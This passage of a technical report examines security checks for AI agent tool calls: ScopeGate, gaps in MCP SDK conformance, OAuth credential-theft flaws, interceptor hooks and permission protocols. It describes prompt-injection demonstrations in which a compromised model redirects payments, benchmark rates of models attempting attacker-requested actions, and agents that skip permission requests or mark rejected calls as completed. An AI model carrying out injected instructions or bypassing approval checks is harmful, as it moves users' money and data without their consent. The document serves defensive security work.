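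Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the agent to certain actions and give it a key with reduced rights. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or payment the model supplies. The audit didn't cover the internals of Stripe's remote MCP service, so Stripe may run more checks there.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem in LangChain with two tools connected to a simulated shop, one that changed the account receiving the shop's money and one that issued refunds. Fixed text replaced the output of a compromised model. It contained a call to switch the receiving account to the attacker's, and LangChain executed it. A similar demonstration in LlamaIndex had the same result. Using fixed text makes the test easy to repeat and shows what the framework does with a bad call, but not how often a real model would make one.

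A companion benchmark provides some evidence on that. It presented an attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task and recorded whether the model tried to carry it out. Twelve cheaper models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. Results varied a lot within each group, and one flagship model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never tried. These figures come from one researcher's scenarios, and they count attempts rather than successful attacks because the test environment blocked any real effects. Still, a company that runs an agent at high volume has a reason to choose a cheaper model, so it may be most at risk from a framework that runs every call that looks valid.

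### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's proposed control, ScopeGate, checks each call after the model has requested it and before the tool runs. It works in five stages.

1. ScopeGate refuses a call if the operator's policy doesn't list the tool.
2. It compares restricted arguments with lists of allowed values. In the demonstration, the only allowed account was the shop's own.
3. For payments and refunds, it checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a set limit.
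4. Some actions need an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request so that it doesn't, for example, pay the same refund twice. ScopeGate refuses the call if a trusted part of the system hasn't supplied the key.
5. It allows a call only if every stage succeeds, and treats an error as a refusal.

No language model takes part in the decision. The operator has to write the policy without using any model output, even indirectly. An attacker may persuade the model to name a different account, but that doesn't change the operator's list of approved accounts.

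In the LangChain demonstration, ScopeGate refused the change of account and the tool never ran. It also refused all 48 calls in a set of attempts to get around the rules, including misspelled tool names, invisible characters and strange amounts. The same set had earlier exposed a bug in a prototype, which let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), a value software can use for an invalid number. The prototype checked whether the amount was above the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. The corrected version allows a payment only if it confirms that the amount is within the range.

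In another test, an AI attacker had 40 tries to get past ScopeGate and was given the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Of the other tries, nine were malformed and two were harmless. ScopeGate was also tested with three models acting as payment agents. Each model attempted an unauthorized payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt.

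There is less evidence that ScopeGate doesn't block legitimate calls. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test and four more in a separate check. But if it wrongly refused one legitimate call in ten, it would still pass a ten-call test about a third of the time. Wrong refusals matter for a default because they raise the opt-out rate.

ScopeGate also enforces only the rules that an operator can write down in advance. If a customer isn't owed a refund, but the amount is below the limit and the account is on the approved list, ScopeGate would allow the refund unless the operator had found another way to write a rule against it. The argument from context therefore still applies to a large share of ordinary mistakes.

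Mellafe Zuvic argues that ScopeGate gives the same protection in an application's own code, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway. This holds only if every call with side effects passes through ScopeGate and the model can't influence the policy. The tests used the version inside the application, so they don't compare the three positions. In practice, the positions differ in how well they meet the first condition, since calls to an agent's built-in tools bypass an MCP SDK.

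LangChain's maintainers couldn't have supplied the list of approved accounts, because only the shop knows which account is its own. But they could have made the framework block tools with side effects until the developer supplied a rule. Anthropic's Agent SDK, which developers use to build agents with Claude Code's machinery, comes closer to this. Anthropic says a tool request goes through a series of hooks and rules, any of which can decide it or send it to a function the developer has written. By default, only reads run without approval. The two toolkits can therefore treat the same unconfigured tool quite differently, even though neither company knows what the finished agent will do.

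### How much an approval prompt protects

A permission prompt protects users only if they refuse the calls they should refuse. Good measurements of this are scarce, and we can't infer it from the share of prompts that people approve. Suppose 1 call in 100 is harmful. A careful user who refuses only that call approves 99%, while a user who clicks yes without reading approves 100% and gets no protection from the prompts.

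Agent makers' explanations at least show that frequent permission prompts bother people. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that before OpenAI introduced model review, Codex users could either approve actions frequently or switch to full access, which removed both the interruptions and the oversight. Anthropic likewise recommends Claude Code's automatic mode for reducing "prompt fatigue". Both companies benefit when their agents work faster with fewer interruptions, so their accounts aren't neutral evidence that people have stopped reading the prompts.

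How a product saves approvals probably affects how carefully people give them. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user complained that they could only approve each call separately or approve the tool permanently. The user wanted an approval that lasted for one chat, to avoid clicking "Run" dozens of times. VS Code already had a similar option in December 2025, when Microsoft's *Use tools in chat* listed approvals for a session, a workspace or all future calls. Users should be able to stop the prompts temporarily without giving up the check permanently.

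Later versions of VS Code can also limit an approval to what the user saw. If a user approves one secure web address in a Copilot session, the approval doesn't extend to its subdomains. Approving a command such as "npm run build" can cover the same command with other arguments, which is more convenient but allows commands the user hasn't seen. For MCP, a user can approve a single tool or everything a server offers.

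Claude Code's automatic mode is meant to prompt the user only when something may be wrong. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. People might read a rare prompt that follows several blocked actions more carefully than the fortieth routine one. An experiment could test this by giving programmers ordinary tasks with a few harmful calls mixed in, then comparing how many of those calls they refuse when prompts are frequent and when prompts are rare.

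## How consistently official SDKs enforce the protocol's rules

Coding assistants that do the same job protect their users in quite different ways, which is one reason to want the checks in shared code. But MCP has official SDKs in ten programming languages, each with its own maintainers. If these SDKs differ a lot in how they enforce the protocol's rules, the protection a product gets from its SDK depends on the language its developers chose.

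### Counting the rules that SDKs leave out

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) checked all ten SDKs against the June 2025 revision of the specification. It counted 275 clauses, each a single rule about what a client or server does. Fifty-nine (21.5%) are MUSTs that always apply, 78 are MUSTs that apply only under some condition, such as using a particular transport, and 138 are recommendations or options.

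The paper treats all but 59 of the clauses, 78.5% of the specification, as optional. That definition is too broad, because a MUST for servers reached over HTTP binds every such server, and those are the ones that strangers can reach. If we count conditional MUSTs as well as universal ones, about half the clauses are binding wherever they apply.

Checking 275 clauses in ten languages by hand would be hard, so the researchers combined ordinary program analysis with a language model. A parser first converts each SDK into a common format that lists its functions, the calls between them and the conditions under which each call runs. The model then generates search terms for each clause, looks them up in the list and reads only the code they lead to. If its confidence in the answer is low, it tries other terms, and as a last resort it searches the whole codebase. A second model-based step assesses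 whether an attacker could exploit each omission.

The tool flagged 1,270 omissions in 2,750 checks. To measure its accuracy, human experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. The last column below roughly corrects each SDK's full count using its error rates in that sample.

| SDK | Clauses flagged as missing | Unconditional MUSTs among them (of 59) | Wrong flags in 20 | Missed omissions in 20 | Corrected estimate |
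|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 20 | 5 | 3 | 90 |
| Python | 93 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 70 |
| C# | 98 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 100 |
| Java | 106 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 110 |
| Rust | 116 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 110 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 150 |
| Ruby | 167 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 160 |
| Swift | 170 | 35 | 0 | 6 | 200 |
| PHP | 202 or 211 | 42 | 3 | 5 | 190 |

Overall, about 86% of the flags were correct, and the tool found about 87% of the real omissions. Each sample had only 20 clauses, so the corrected figures have wide margins of error and the ranking among the top SDKs is unreliable. Go has the fewest flags, for example, but Python may well have the fewest real omissions. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to come from sampling error, so developers who pick Swift or PHP get an SDK that implements far fewer of the protocol's rules than the Python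 or Go SDK does.

The paper gives two counts for PHP, 211 in its table of results and 202 in its text. The table lists 73 clauses as implemented in PHP, so only 202 fits a total of 275. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.

Across the ten SDKs that Yang and colleagues studied, their tool flagged about 47% of the unconditional MUSTs as missing and about 46% of all other clauses. Whether a rule was mandatory seems to have made almost no difference to whether maintainers implemented it. Most omissions do involve optional clauses, but most clauses are optional. The numbers therefore don't support Yang and colleagues' own explanation. They blame the specification, arguing that maintainers mostly follow the mandatory rules and skip the optional ones, and that MCP has so many optional rules because it has to suit very different agents.

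This may be partly because some MUSTs, such as the one about "proper access controls", are the responsibility of a server's author, not a library. But the figures also cast doubt on the paper's recommendation to turn the most important SHOULDs into MUSTs. Somebody would also have to test whether the SDKs comply.

The counts cover the June 2025 specification and the SDKs as they stood at the time of the count. The project has since revised the specification twice, and the July 2026 revision removed some of the features that the clauses governed. The Python and TypeScript SDKs have also had new major versions.

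### Two omissions in the Python SDK

One of the paper's main examples is the notice that a server SHOULD send when its list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, the code that updates a tool also sends the notice. The Python SDK has a function that sends it, but the function that adds a tool doesn't call that function, so clients aren't notified unless the developer knows to call both.

The omission matters more for honest servers than for malicious ones. Yang and colleagues present it as an opening for a malicious server to slip hidden instructions into a tool's description without alerting anyone, but whoever runs such a server controls its code and could leave the notice out with any SDK. A client that asks for fresh approval whenever a notice arrives will miss changes on every Python server whose author didn't know about the second function. A client that keeps a fingerprint of the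 approved descriptions and compares it with the current ones would catch changes on both kinds of server without needing the notice.

The second example is more serious because the fault is in the client, which the attacker doesn't control. A client MUST NOT send an MCP server a token that wasn't issued by that server's own login server. Before sending a token, the Python client checked that it had an unexpired one, but not who had issued it. An agent connected to a payroll server and a calendar server could therefore send the payroll token to the calendar server, whose operator could try to use it.

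Like the audience check, this check needs no product context. The Python maintainers labelled the report P0, their top priority, and marked it as a good first issue for new contributors, so they presumably expected a simple fix.

### How many of the omissions are dangerous

The tool labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions exploitable, but that high share reflects the breadth of the test more than the state of the SDKs. An omission counts as exploitable if it would let an attacker control a message's content or timing, and nearly every rule in a messaging protocol is about one or the other. One of the paper's examples is an omitted recommendation to let developers configure how often a program sends a ping, a message that checks whether the other side is still there. In theory, an attacker could send pings until the recipient runs out of resources. The Python maintainers accepted that report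 too, but labelled it P3.

The researchers reported only 26 of the 1,265 to maintainers, who acknowledged 20. Twenty of the 26 reports went to the Python SDK, two to Go and one to TypeScript, and three went through the project's private security channel. No report went to the maintainers of the other seven SDKs, which include the four with the most omissions.

The researchers also left the attacks out of their public reports to avoid helping attackers, and described each problem as a missing feature. That was responsible, but it means an acknowledgment usually confirms only that a rule is missing. We can be fairly confident that the SDKs omit many rules and omit them unevenly, but we don't yet know how many of the omissions are dangerous.

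### Breaches of rules and gaps in the rules

A missing check can mean that an SDK breaks a rule, or that the specification never contained one. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. It calls a failed check non-conformance if the specification uses MUST, and a recommendation gap if it uses SHOULD. If the specification doesn't mention a control that the researchers think a secure protocol needs, the paper calls this a design gap.

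The study covered one SDK version for each of five protocols, so its results can't show differences between programming languages. The protocols were MCP (SDK version 1.26.0); the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), through which agents delegate work to each other; the Agent Network Protocol, which centres on proving identity; the Agent Communication Protocol; and the Agent Client Protocol, which gives coding agents access to a developer's environment.

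Their system, AgentThread, turns each protocol's clauses into a model written in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next. A program then searches for a sequence of at most 12 operations that ends in a state the security rule forbids. Where possible, the researchers replay that sequence against the real SDK, because a flaw in the model may not exist in the software. In one MCP case, a check of the model revealed a gap in how sessions worked, but the SDK's HTTP code made up for it.

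Applying eleven checks to five protocols gives 55 combinations. The protocol's text allowed an unsafe result in 35 of them, ten passed, and ten didn't apply or weren't checked. The researchers list 12 of the 35 as confirmed in an implementation. That count may be too low, because their separate summary of the 80 tests includes further failures in the Agent Client Protocol and Agent Network Protocol SDKs.

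For MCP, five checks failed in both the specification's text and the SDK: user consent, audit records, credential handling, proof of a tool's identity, and sanitising of tool results. Only the last failure clearly breaches a MUST, which requires servers to sanitise what their tools return. When the researchers sent five pieces of text containing hostile instructions through the SDK, it passed all five on unchanged. Official example servers for fetching web pages, querying a database and working with Git also let such text through.

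The SDK falls short of the protocol's text here, but it is hard to see what it should have done, since nobody knows how to deliver what the text calls for. Automatic escaping wouldn't help, because an instruction to email somebody's salary needs only ordinary words, and a server that fetches web pages has to return those. SDK maintainers could strip out invisible characters, but no library can reliably separate a hostile sentence from a harmless one.

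The credential finding is milder. In the model, a session's credential stayed valid after the client closed the session. The specification only recommended limits on how long tokens last, so Zheng and colleagues count this as a recommendation gap.

They also recorded who was supposed to apply each control in four of the protocols. In 18 of the 32 gaps, the specification made somebody responsible for the control but the SDK had no mechanism for it. Among the controls that bear directly on security, only the Agent Network Protocol's identity check had both an owner and working enforcement. On this evidence, products inherit very little protection from agent SDKs today.

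The study also found problems that a perfect SDK wouldn't solve. The researchers modelled eight pairings in which an application connects one protocol to another or chains two MCP servers, and 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In one pairing, hostile text from an MCP tool enters a program that coordinates agents over A2A, and an agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. An SDK for either protocol handles only its own half of that sequence. The researchers replayed only two of the pairings in running software, so most of these failures have been shown only in the models, and the results don't show how common such failures are in practice.

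### The September login flaw in the Python SDK

In 2026 the maintainers of the two most prominent SDKs added several missing checks, but some had no effect until developers took a further step.

The Python flaw closely resembled the one Yang and colleagues had reported. When a client has to log in, it asks the MCP server where the login server is. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the SDK didn't always check the answer. A malicious server could name a login server that the attacker ran. It could also give the real login server's name with the attacker's address, so that the client sent the credentials to the attacker.

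The client then sent the attacker its secret, a long-lived password for the application itself, along with the login code and the PKCE proof key. PKCE can't protect a login code when the attacker also has the key. Cycode, the security firm that found the flaw, used the stolen details in a test to get a valid token from the real login service.

Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix. Installing either one removes the vulnerability in applications where a person signs in, although developers should also clear old registrations that the SDK saved. For two login methods meant for unattended programs, the maintainers' advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", meaning that the developer has to name the login server the credentials belong to.

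The unattended methods are also more dangerous, scoring 7.5 out of 10 for severity against 6.5, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for somebody to sign in. Version 1.30.0 warns about the missing setting, but Python hides that warning by default. Engineers running an overnight job could install the security update, see no warning and remain exposed whenever the job connects to a server they don't control.

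An unattended program receives its credentials in advance, and only the people who set it up know which login server they are for, so the SDK can't determine this itself. But the maintainers could have made the SDK refuse to log in until a developer supplied the server's name, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends. They kept the old behaviour, presumably to avoid breaking existing programs.

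The case also shows that developers can learn little from a tick in a comparison table. At the end of July, *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0*, a compatibility page from the gateway vendor Zuplo, listed that version as the only client in its table that validated the issuer. Zuplo's page for the older line, *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0*, recorded no such validation. Yet both versions had the September flaw. The two findings probably concern different checks. The July revision's defence against the mix-up attack doesn't help if a malicious MCP server has already steered the client to the attacker's login server, because the client has then recorded the attacker's issuer name and the comparison succeeds.

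### The October advisories for the TypeScript SDK

On 20 October 2026 the project published five security advisories for the TypeScript SDK. Cornelißen (2026) reviewed them in *MCP-SDK*, an article for the German site KIberblick, and found that installing the update wasn't enough for three of the five.

| Flaw | What the update does | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| One client can receive another's reply | Refuses to share a server or transport object between clients | Rewrite the code so that it creates these objects for each request or session |
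| A server accepts tokens meant for another service | Adds an audience check that is off by default | Turn the check on and supply the token's audience |
| One request can use up a server's memory | Adds a limit on the size of tool inputs that is off by default | Choose the limit |
| A client forwards keys and message contents when a server redirects it to another domain | Follows redirects only within the same site | Nothing, apart from replacing keys that may have leaked |
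| Experimental long-running tasks aren't tied to the session that started them | Ties them to it | Nothing |

The replies were mixed up because different clients use the same request numbers. Each client numbers its requests from zero, so two clients will normally both have a request 0 and a request 1. If a developer creates one server object at startup and uses it for every client, the SDK can match a reply to the wrong client's request. One customer could then receive another customer's data.

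A developer had good reason to write the code that way, because the official packages that connect the SDK to popular web frameworks used this pattern in their examples. The updated SDK refuses the second connection, so a server built on the old examples stops working until somebody rewrites it. The failure is inconvenient but obvious, and the server no longer leaks data.

GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a February advisory, describes the same leak in the SDK's 1.x line. The maintainers fixed it there in version 1.26.0, but the 2.x line had it again from its first release. The February fix was also slow to reach some products. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), the mcp-handler package still accepted the faulty SDK versions until its own release 1.1.0. The package had no bug of its own, but its users were exposed to the SDK's. The advisory telling them about this came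 out on 1 April, eight weeks after the original.

The token flaw matters most to the question of where checks belong, because it concerns the audience check, which has the strongest case for being in the SDK. The specification requires every MCP server to reject tokens that weren't issued for it, the rule applies the same way in every product, and a library can do the comparison. Yet the TypeScript SDK didn't have this check until October 2026. Before then, a payroll server built on the SDK would have accepted a token issued for the calendar server unless its developers had written the check themselves.

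Developers still have to take two steps to turn the check on. They have to tell the SDK which audience to expect, and their own token-verification code has to give the SDK the audience it finds. Cornelißen points out that if a developer takes only the first step, every request will be refused. A developer who takes neither step won't notice anything wrong, and their server will keep accepting the wrong tokens.

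An attacker could exploit the memory flaw without logging in, by sending one request that contained a very large number of small items but stayed within the SDK's standard 4 MiB size limit. The right input limit depends on the tool, since one that imports spreadsheets needs larger inputs than one that looks up a name. But the maintainers could have set a generous default and let developers raise it.

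### Conformance tests

A conformance test exchanges messages with an SDK to check whether it behaves as the specification requires. When Yang and colleagues sent in their reports, MCP's maintainers answered that many of the problems overlapped with an open proposal for such tests. They marked five of the Python reports as duplicates of that proposal and asked the researchers to contribute tests that demonstrate the failures. The paper says in some places that its tool was invited into the project and in others that the tool is already being integrated. The messages it quotes show only the invitation and a plan to build the tests in a separate repository and hold a vote on the process.

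The tests now help decide each SDK's tier, and they evidently find real gaps. The PHP SDK failed nearly all of its scored login tests in August and also had the most flagged omissions in the clause study.

Still, an SDK with a perfect score may break rules that the tests don't cover. Testing a server SDK also requires somebody to build a server with it. If that person creates a new server object for each client, turns on the audience check and names the issuer, the SDK can pass while developers who copied the official examples remain exposed. Maintainers could address this by also running the tests against the published examples with default settings. A test of that kind with two clients could have caught the mixed-up replies, and one with a token for another service could have caught the missing audience check.

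Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle to checking more rules. The clause study's model-based analysis of all ten SDKs cost $541.87, or about 20 cents per clause. Maintainers could run the analysis on each new version and look only at what had changed. About one flag in seven was wrong, so a person would need to review the results before the maintainers blocked a release.

### Disclosure across SDKs

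Ten teams implement the same specification, so a mistake in one SDK often appears in another. If one team publishes its fix first, attackers can use it to look for the same mistake in other SDKs. Under Model Context Protocol's security policy, maintainers who receive a report should therefore check whether other official SDKs have the same problem and work with those teams to release fixes and advisories together. If the cause is in the specification, they should report it to the specification's maintainers.

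On 2 December 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) for the TypeScript SDK and GitHub's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2025) for the Python SDK appeared within about an hour and a half of each other. Both concerned DNS rebinding, an attack in which a hostile website makes its own address point to the visitor's machine, so the visitor's browser sends requests to a server running there. A server can guard against this by checking which address the browser's request names. The TypeScript SDK already had this protection but left it off by default, and new versions of both SDKs turned it on for servers that run locally.

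According to GitLab's copy of the TypeScript advisory, the new default covers only servers created with the SDK's own helper function, so developers with a custom set-up have to add the check themselves. The Python advisory contains a similar exception.

The search for the same flaw elsewhere had also missed a case inside the Python SDK. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) reported that the SDK's WebSocket transport, an older connection method already marked for removal, had never applied the address check that the other HTTP transports used. Coordinating ten teams is harder than searching one codebase, so the December pair is encouraging but doesn't show how well the policy usually works.

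### What uneven SDKs do to each position

Advocates of SDK enforcement can't assume that products already inherit it. A product's protection depends on the language, version and settings its developers chose, and sometimes on whether they followed an incorrect official example. Mistakes by the Python and TypeScript maintainers also spread to the products built on their code, which is the correlated failure that a shared check risks.

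None of this shows that SDKs can't enforce the protocol's rules. The TypeScript SDK sends the notice that the Python SDK omits, so the rule is evidently practical to implement. The redirect fix protects every client that installs it, with no extra work from the developer. Most of the fixes in this section were small once someone had found the problem.

The evidence also doesn't show that application developers would do better. Yang and colleagues measured ten libraries, but nobody seems to have done the same for the thousands of applications whose developers write their own checks. Until October, developers had to write the audience check on a TypeScript server themselves. We don't know how many did, but the repeated mistakes in OX Security's cases give little reason to expect that most did. The finding about combined protocols does support putting checks in the application, since only the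 application handles both connections.

Enforcement is harder when an SDK can run a check only if the developer supplies information, such as the issuer or the audience. The maintainers must decide what happens when that information is missing. Both SDKs let the program run without the check, which avoids breaking existing users' programs during an update but leaves the least attentive users exposed. A new major version is the natural time to require the information, because developers already expect to change their code. Both SDKs reached version 2.0.0 in 2026, but developers can still start a new project with either one today without supplying it.

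## Standard hooks in the SDK, rules set by each product

For the TypeScript SDK's new audience check, the SDK's maintainers wrote the comparison, and each server's developers supply the expected value. A third position in the dispute is to divide the work the same way for checks that depend on the product. The SDK would pause every tool call at a standard hook and run whatever rule the product's developers had attached there.

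This answers the main objection to fixed SDK rules. Using the same SDK code, a coding assistant could attach a rule that shows its user a prompt, the nightly job could attach one that allows any deletion inside its container, and the customer-service company could attach one that blocks the deletion of billing records.

Many products already have their own hooks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber lists Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw among the coding agents whose makers developed hooks independently. It also cites research in which agents followed policy 48% of the time on their own and 93% when separate software checked their actions. This supports checking actions outside the model, but it doesn't show whether the hook belongs in an SDK, a product or a gateway. Because each maker designed its own hooks, a company that uses three of these products may have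 to write its rules three times.

### How MCP interceptors work

The standard hooks proposed for MCP are called interceptors. An interceptor can be a validator, which inspects a message and returns a pass or a fail, or a mutator, which returns a changed version. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), two Bloomberg employees, run a sentence containing a social security number through both in their talk *Interceptors for MCP*. The validator blocks the sentence, and the mutator blanks out the number.

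Each interceptor declares which events it handles, such as a tool call, and whether it handles the request, the response or both. A client finds the available interceptors by sending an interceptors/list message. To use one, it sends interceptor/invoke with the interceptor's name, the event and the message to check. *MCP interceptors* (2026), a post by the login software company WorkOS, gives an example in which an MCP server requests a bank routing number from the user. A validator receives the request and returns a fail that names the field, so the client can drop the request before the user sees it.

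The order of the checks depends on which way data is crossing a trust boundary, the line between software that one party controls and software that it doesn't. Before data leaves, the mutators run first, so the validators check exactly what the client will send. When data arrives, the validators run first, so the mutators work only on data that has passed. For example, if a support ticket contains a phone number, a mutator removes the number and a validator confirms that none is left before the client sends the ticket. At the other end, validators check the ticket before a mutator adapts it for the tool.

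In the sequence for arriving data, nothing checks the last mutator's output. If a faulty mutator converts pounds to pence twice, a £40 refund that passed a limit check reaches the tool as £4,000. The tool's own code would have to catch the error.

Validators don't change the message, so they can all run at once. Mutators run one after another, in an order based on a number each one declares. That number can differ between requests and responses because, as WorkOS explains, a client should redact a message before compressing it but has to decompress a reply before finding anything to redact.

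In April, Degiorgio (2026) revised the draft in *Updated SEP* to cover interceptors that fail. Each interceptor now has a failOpen setting, which controls what happens if it crashes or takes too long. The default must be false, which blocks the message. A developer can set it to true for an individual interceptor, and the message then continues unchecked. The draft gives a logger as an example of an interceptor for which this is harmless.

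The same revision added an audit mode, in which a validator logs violations without blocking them and a mutator works out its change without applying it. The original draft had a separate third type for observation. Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank wanted to keep that type, because he thinks of a validator as something whose result matters. Degiorgio replied that audit mode lets a company run its real rule for a while, read what it would have blocked, and then enforce it by changing one field.

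Degiorgio has the better argument here. Wrong refusals are a main reason developers switch checks off, and audit mode lets them count those refusals before they enforce a rule. But a rule can also stay in audit mode for years, where it is listed among the company's interceptors but blocks nothing.

### Inside the process, beside it or somewhere else

The draft lets an interceptor run inside the application or server, in a separate program beside it (a sidecar), or as a remote service. Where it runs affects who can bypass the check and who receives the data.

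A check that runs inside the process is an ordinary function. It is fast and doesn't send the message anywhere else, but it must be written separately for each programming language, and whoever controls the program can remove it. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Interceptors* (2026) describes an experimental version for Go. At the end of April, the package included its own copy of the Go SDK, to which the developers had added the messages that interceptors need.

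The Go package's sample validator shows how easily a rule can go wrong without crashing. It reads a call's contents without checking that the read succeeded, then approves the call. A comment marks where the developer should add the real check. If a developer adds a refund limit there and the model sends the amount as text instead of a number, Go leaves the amount at zero. Zero is below any limit, so the validator approves the call, and a refund tool that accepts text will issue the refund. The failOpen setting makes no difference, because the rule ran and returned a pass. ScopeGate's prototype had a similar bug with amounts that weren't numbers.

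A sidecar works with any programming language. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026) describes plans for one such product to follow the draft. Its sidecar normally sits in the path of the traffic, so it can stop a message itself. The plans also include support for interceptor/invoke, where the client sends a copy of the message and is responsible for acting on the answer. A client that ignores the answer, or never asks for one, can still make the call.

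With a remote service, a company can change a rule once for all its agents. But each check requires a network request, and the service receives everything it checks, including any personal data it is meant to remove.

The April revision gave the SDK a larger role. In the original draft, a client could send a server one protocol message asking it to run a series of interceptors. Degiorgio replaced that message with helper code in the client's SDK, which finds, sorts and invokes the interceptors, then combines the results. The client's developers have to use that code or write their own.

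### Bloomberg's reasons

Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* set up a working group on 21 April 2026. Three of its four initial leads worked at Bloomberg and the fourth, Pedersen, at Saxo Bank, so the proposal comes largely from regulated finance. By July, the group had a fifth lead, Ola Hungerford of the retailer Nordstrom.

The charter's main argument is that a standard interface would reduce duplicated work. Companies already put their own filters and gateways in front of MCP, and each client needs a separate integration with each of them. Ten clients and six filters can require 60 integrations. With a standard interface, each client and each filter would need only one, for a total of 16. Degiorgio and Chan argue that MCP solved this problem for data sources, but that the same problem has now reappeared one layer up, in the filters.

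The saving is largest for checks that work on any message, such as the group's sample interceptors, which redact personal data, check messages against a schema and keep an audit log. A product's rules are harder to reuse. A validator that reads "amount" in pounds won't work with another server's refund tool that calls the same field "value" and counts in pence, even if both servers fully support interceptors.

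Bloomberg also wants its controls to apply every time. *Building Trust Into the Protocol*, a post by the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), reports a talk by Ania Musial, who heads AI platform product at Bloomberg. In January 2026 Bloomberg launched ASKB, an agent for the financial professionals who use its terminal. The company wants to avoid risks such as disclosing non-public information, giving unauthorised financial advice and manipulating markets. According to the post, interceptors apply Bloomberg's controls "deterministically".

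That is true of the hook, which runs on every message, but not necessarily of the judgement inside the rule, since deciding whether a paragraph amounts to financial advice is hard for people too. In one of Bloomberg's examples, a validator checks something simpler and rejects an answer if the source it cites doesn't exist. An answer that cites a real source would presumably pass even if the source doesn't support it.

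The charter's scope is wider than MCP. It covers tool calls, requests to the model and custom workflows, so a company could in principle apply the same rules to an agent's built-in tools. But the host application's developers would have to send those actions to the hook. Under the charter, the group won't standardise the internals of host applications, and Claude Code's own hook engine is given as an example.

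### Where the proposal stands

MCP has not accepted the proposal. According to MCP Hangar, the original issue closed on 22 April and was replaced by a refined specification, which was still open in May. As of 28 November, the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals did not list interceptors. The July release deprecated Roots and Sampling (a feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text). The early draft included hooks for both, so those hooks may have to be removed.

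Even if the interceptor proposal were accepted, that wouldn't put a hook in every product. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* lists the interceptor work as experimental, the first of three stages, when its developers may change anything at any time. To reach the second stage, the work needs an accepted proposal and a working version in an official SDK. The third stage requires a second proposal, a conformance test, and a client and server that work together but were written by different people.

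At each of these stages, SDK maintainers may decline to support an extension, and those who support it must leave it off by default. Developers who never look for security options therefore wouldn't get the hook. The working group could also meet its goals without reaching most of these developers, because its charter requires versions in at least two top-tier SDKs and names Go and C#, not Python or TypeScript.

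Core Maintainers can avoid some of this by accepting a proposal that moves the extension into the main specification. Developers would then have a standard hook without opting in, but somebody would still have to write the rule.

### Other ways to divide the work

Several other designs also share one part of the job and leave the rest to each product.

| Design | What everyone shares | What each product or company decides | Who has to be trusted |
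|---|---|---|---|
| MCP interceptors | How to list and call checks, and their order | The rules, and whether to install any | Whoever runs the interceptor, and the client or server that must obey it |
| Agent Control Standard | Hooks in agent platforms, and a way to attach policies to them | The policies | The platform's developers, who must send every action through the hooks |
| Agent Client Protocol permission requests | The format of the question and the answer | When to ask, and who or what answers | The agent, which must ask first and then obey |
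| MCP tool annotations | A small set of labels | How much weight to give each label | The server's author |
| Gateway | Usually the MCP messages themselves | The rules, and which traffic must pass through | Whoever runs the gateway and closes the other routes |

The *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* puts the hooks in the agent platform and aims for policies that work on any platform. Fogel (2026) argues for this design because one agent may start in a code editor, call an MCP server, run in a build system and write to an online service, while the controls at each step don't follow it to the next. Fogel's employer, the security company Pillar, is one of the standard's founding contributors. Version 0.1.0 came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel, and the standard now belongs to a project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance.

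Unlike a hook in an MCP SDK, a hook in the platform can cover built-in tools too. But the platform's developers still have to connect it to every kind of action, or it could have the same gap as Agno's confirmation setting, which missed MCP tools.

The new standards may also recreate the duplication they are supposed to end. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification, which shares the abbreviation ACS. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)*, the documentation for a gateway product, follows another OWASP specification, AOS. AOS hooks send each action to a "Guardian Agent" that can allow, deny or modify it. A company that writes its rules for one of these formats may have to translate them for another.

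The Agent Client Protocol connects a coding agent to a client, the program its user sees, which is usually a code editor. Before a tool call, the agent can request permission by sending the client a description of the action and a list of possible answers, and the client returns the user's decision. The editor's makers can design their own prompt or apply a company's policy, and the agent's makers don't need to know which.

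The weak point is that the agent carries out the call itself. Under the Agent Client Protocol specification, an agent MAY ask for permission but does not have to, and even a careful permission policy in the editor has no effect if the agent never asks. jflam, a GitHub user, reported that the command-line version of Copilot approved file changes and commands internally without asking the client. jflam considered this a departure from the protocol, but the word MAY appears to allow it. In *ACP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a reply to another user's bug report states that Cursor's agent never sent the permission request and that it marked a call as completed after rejecting it.

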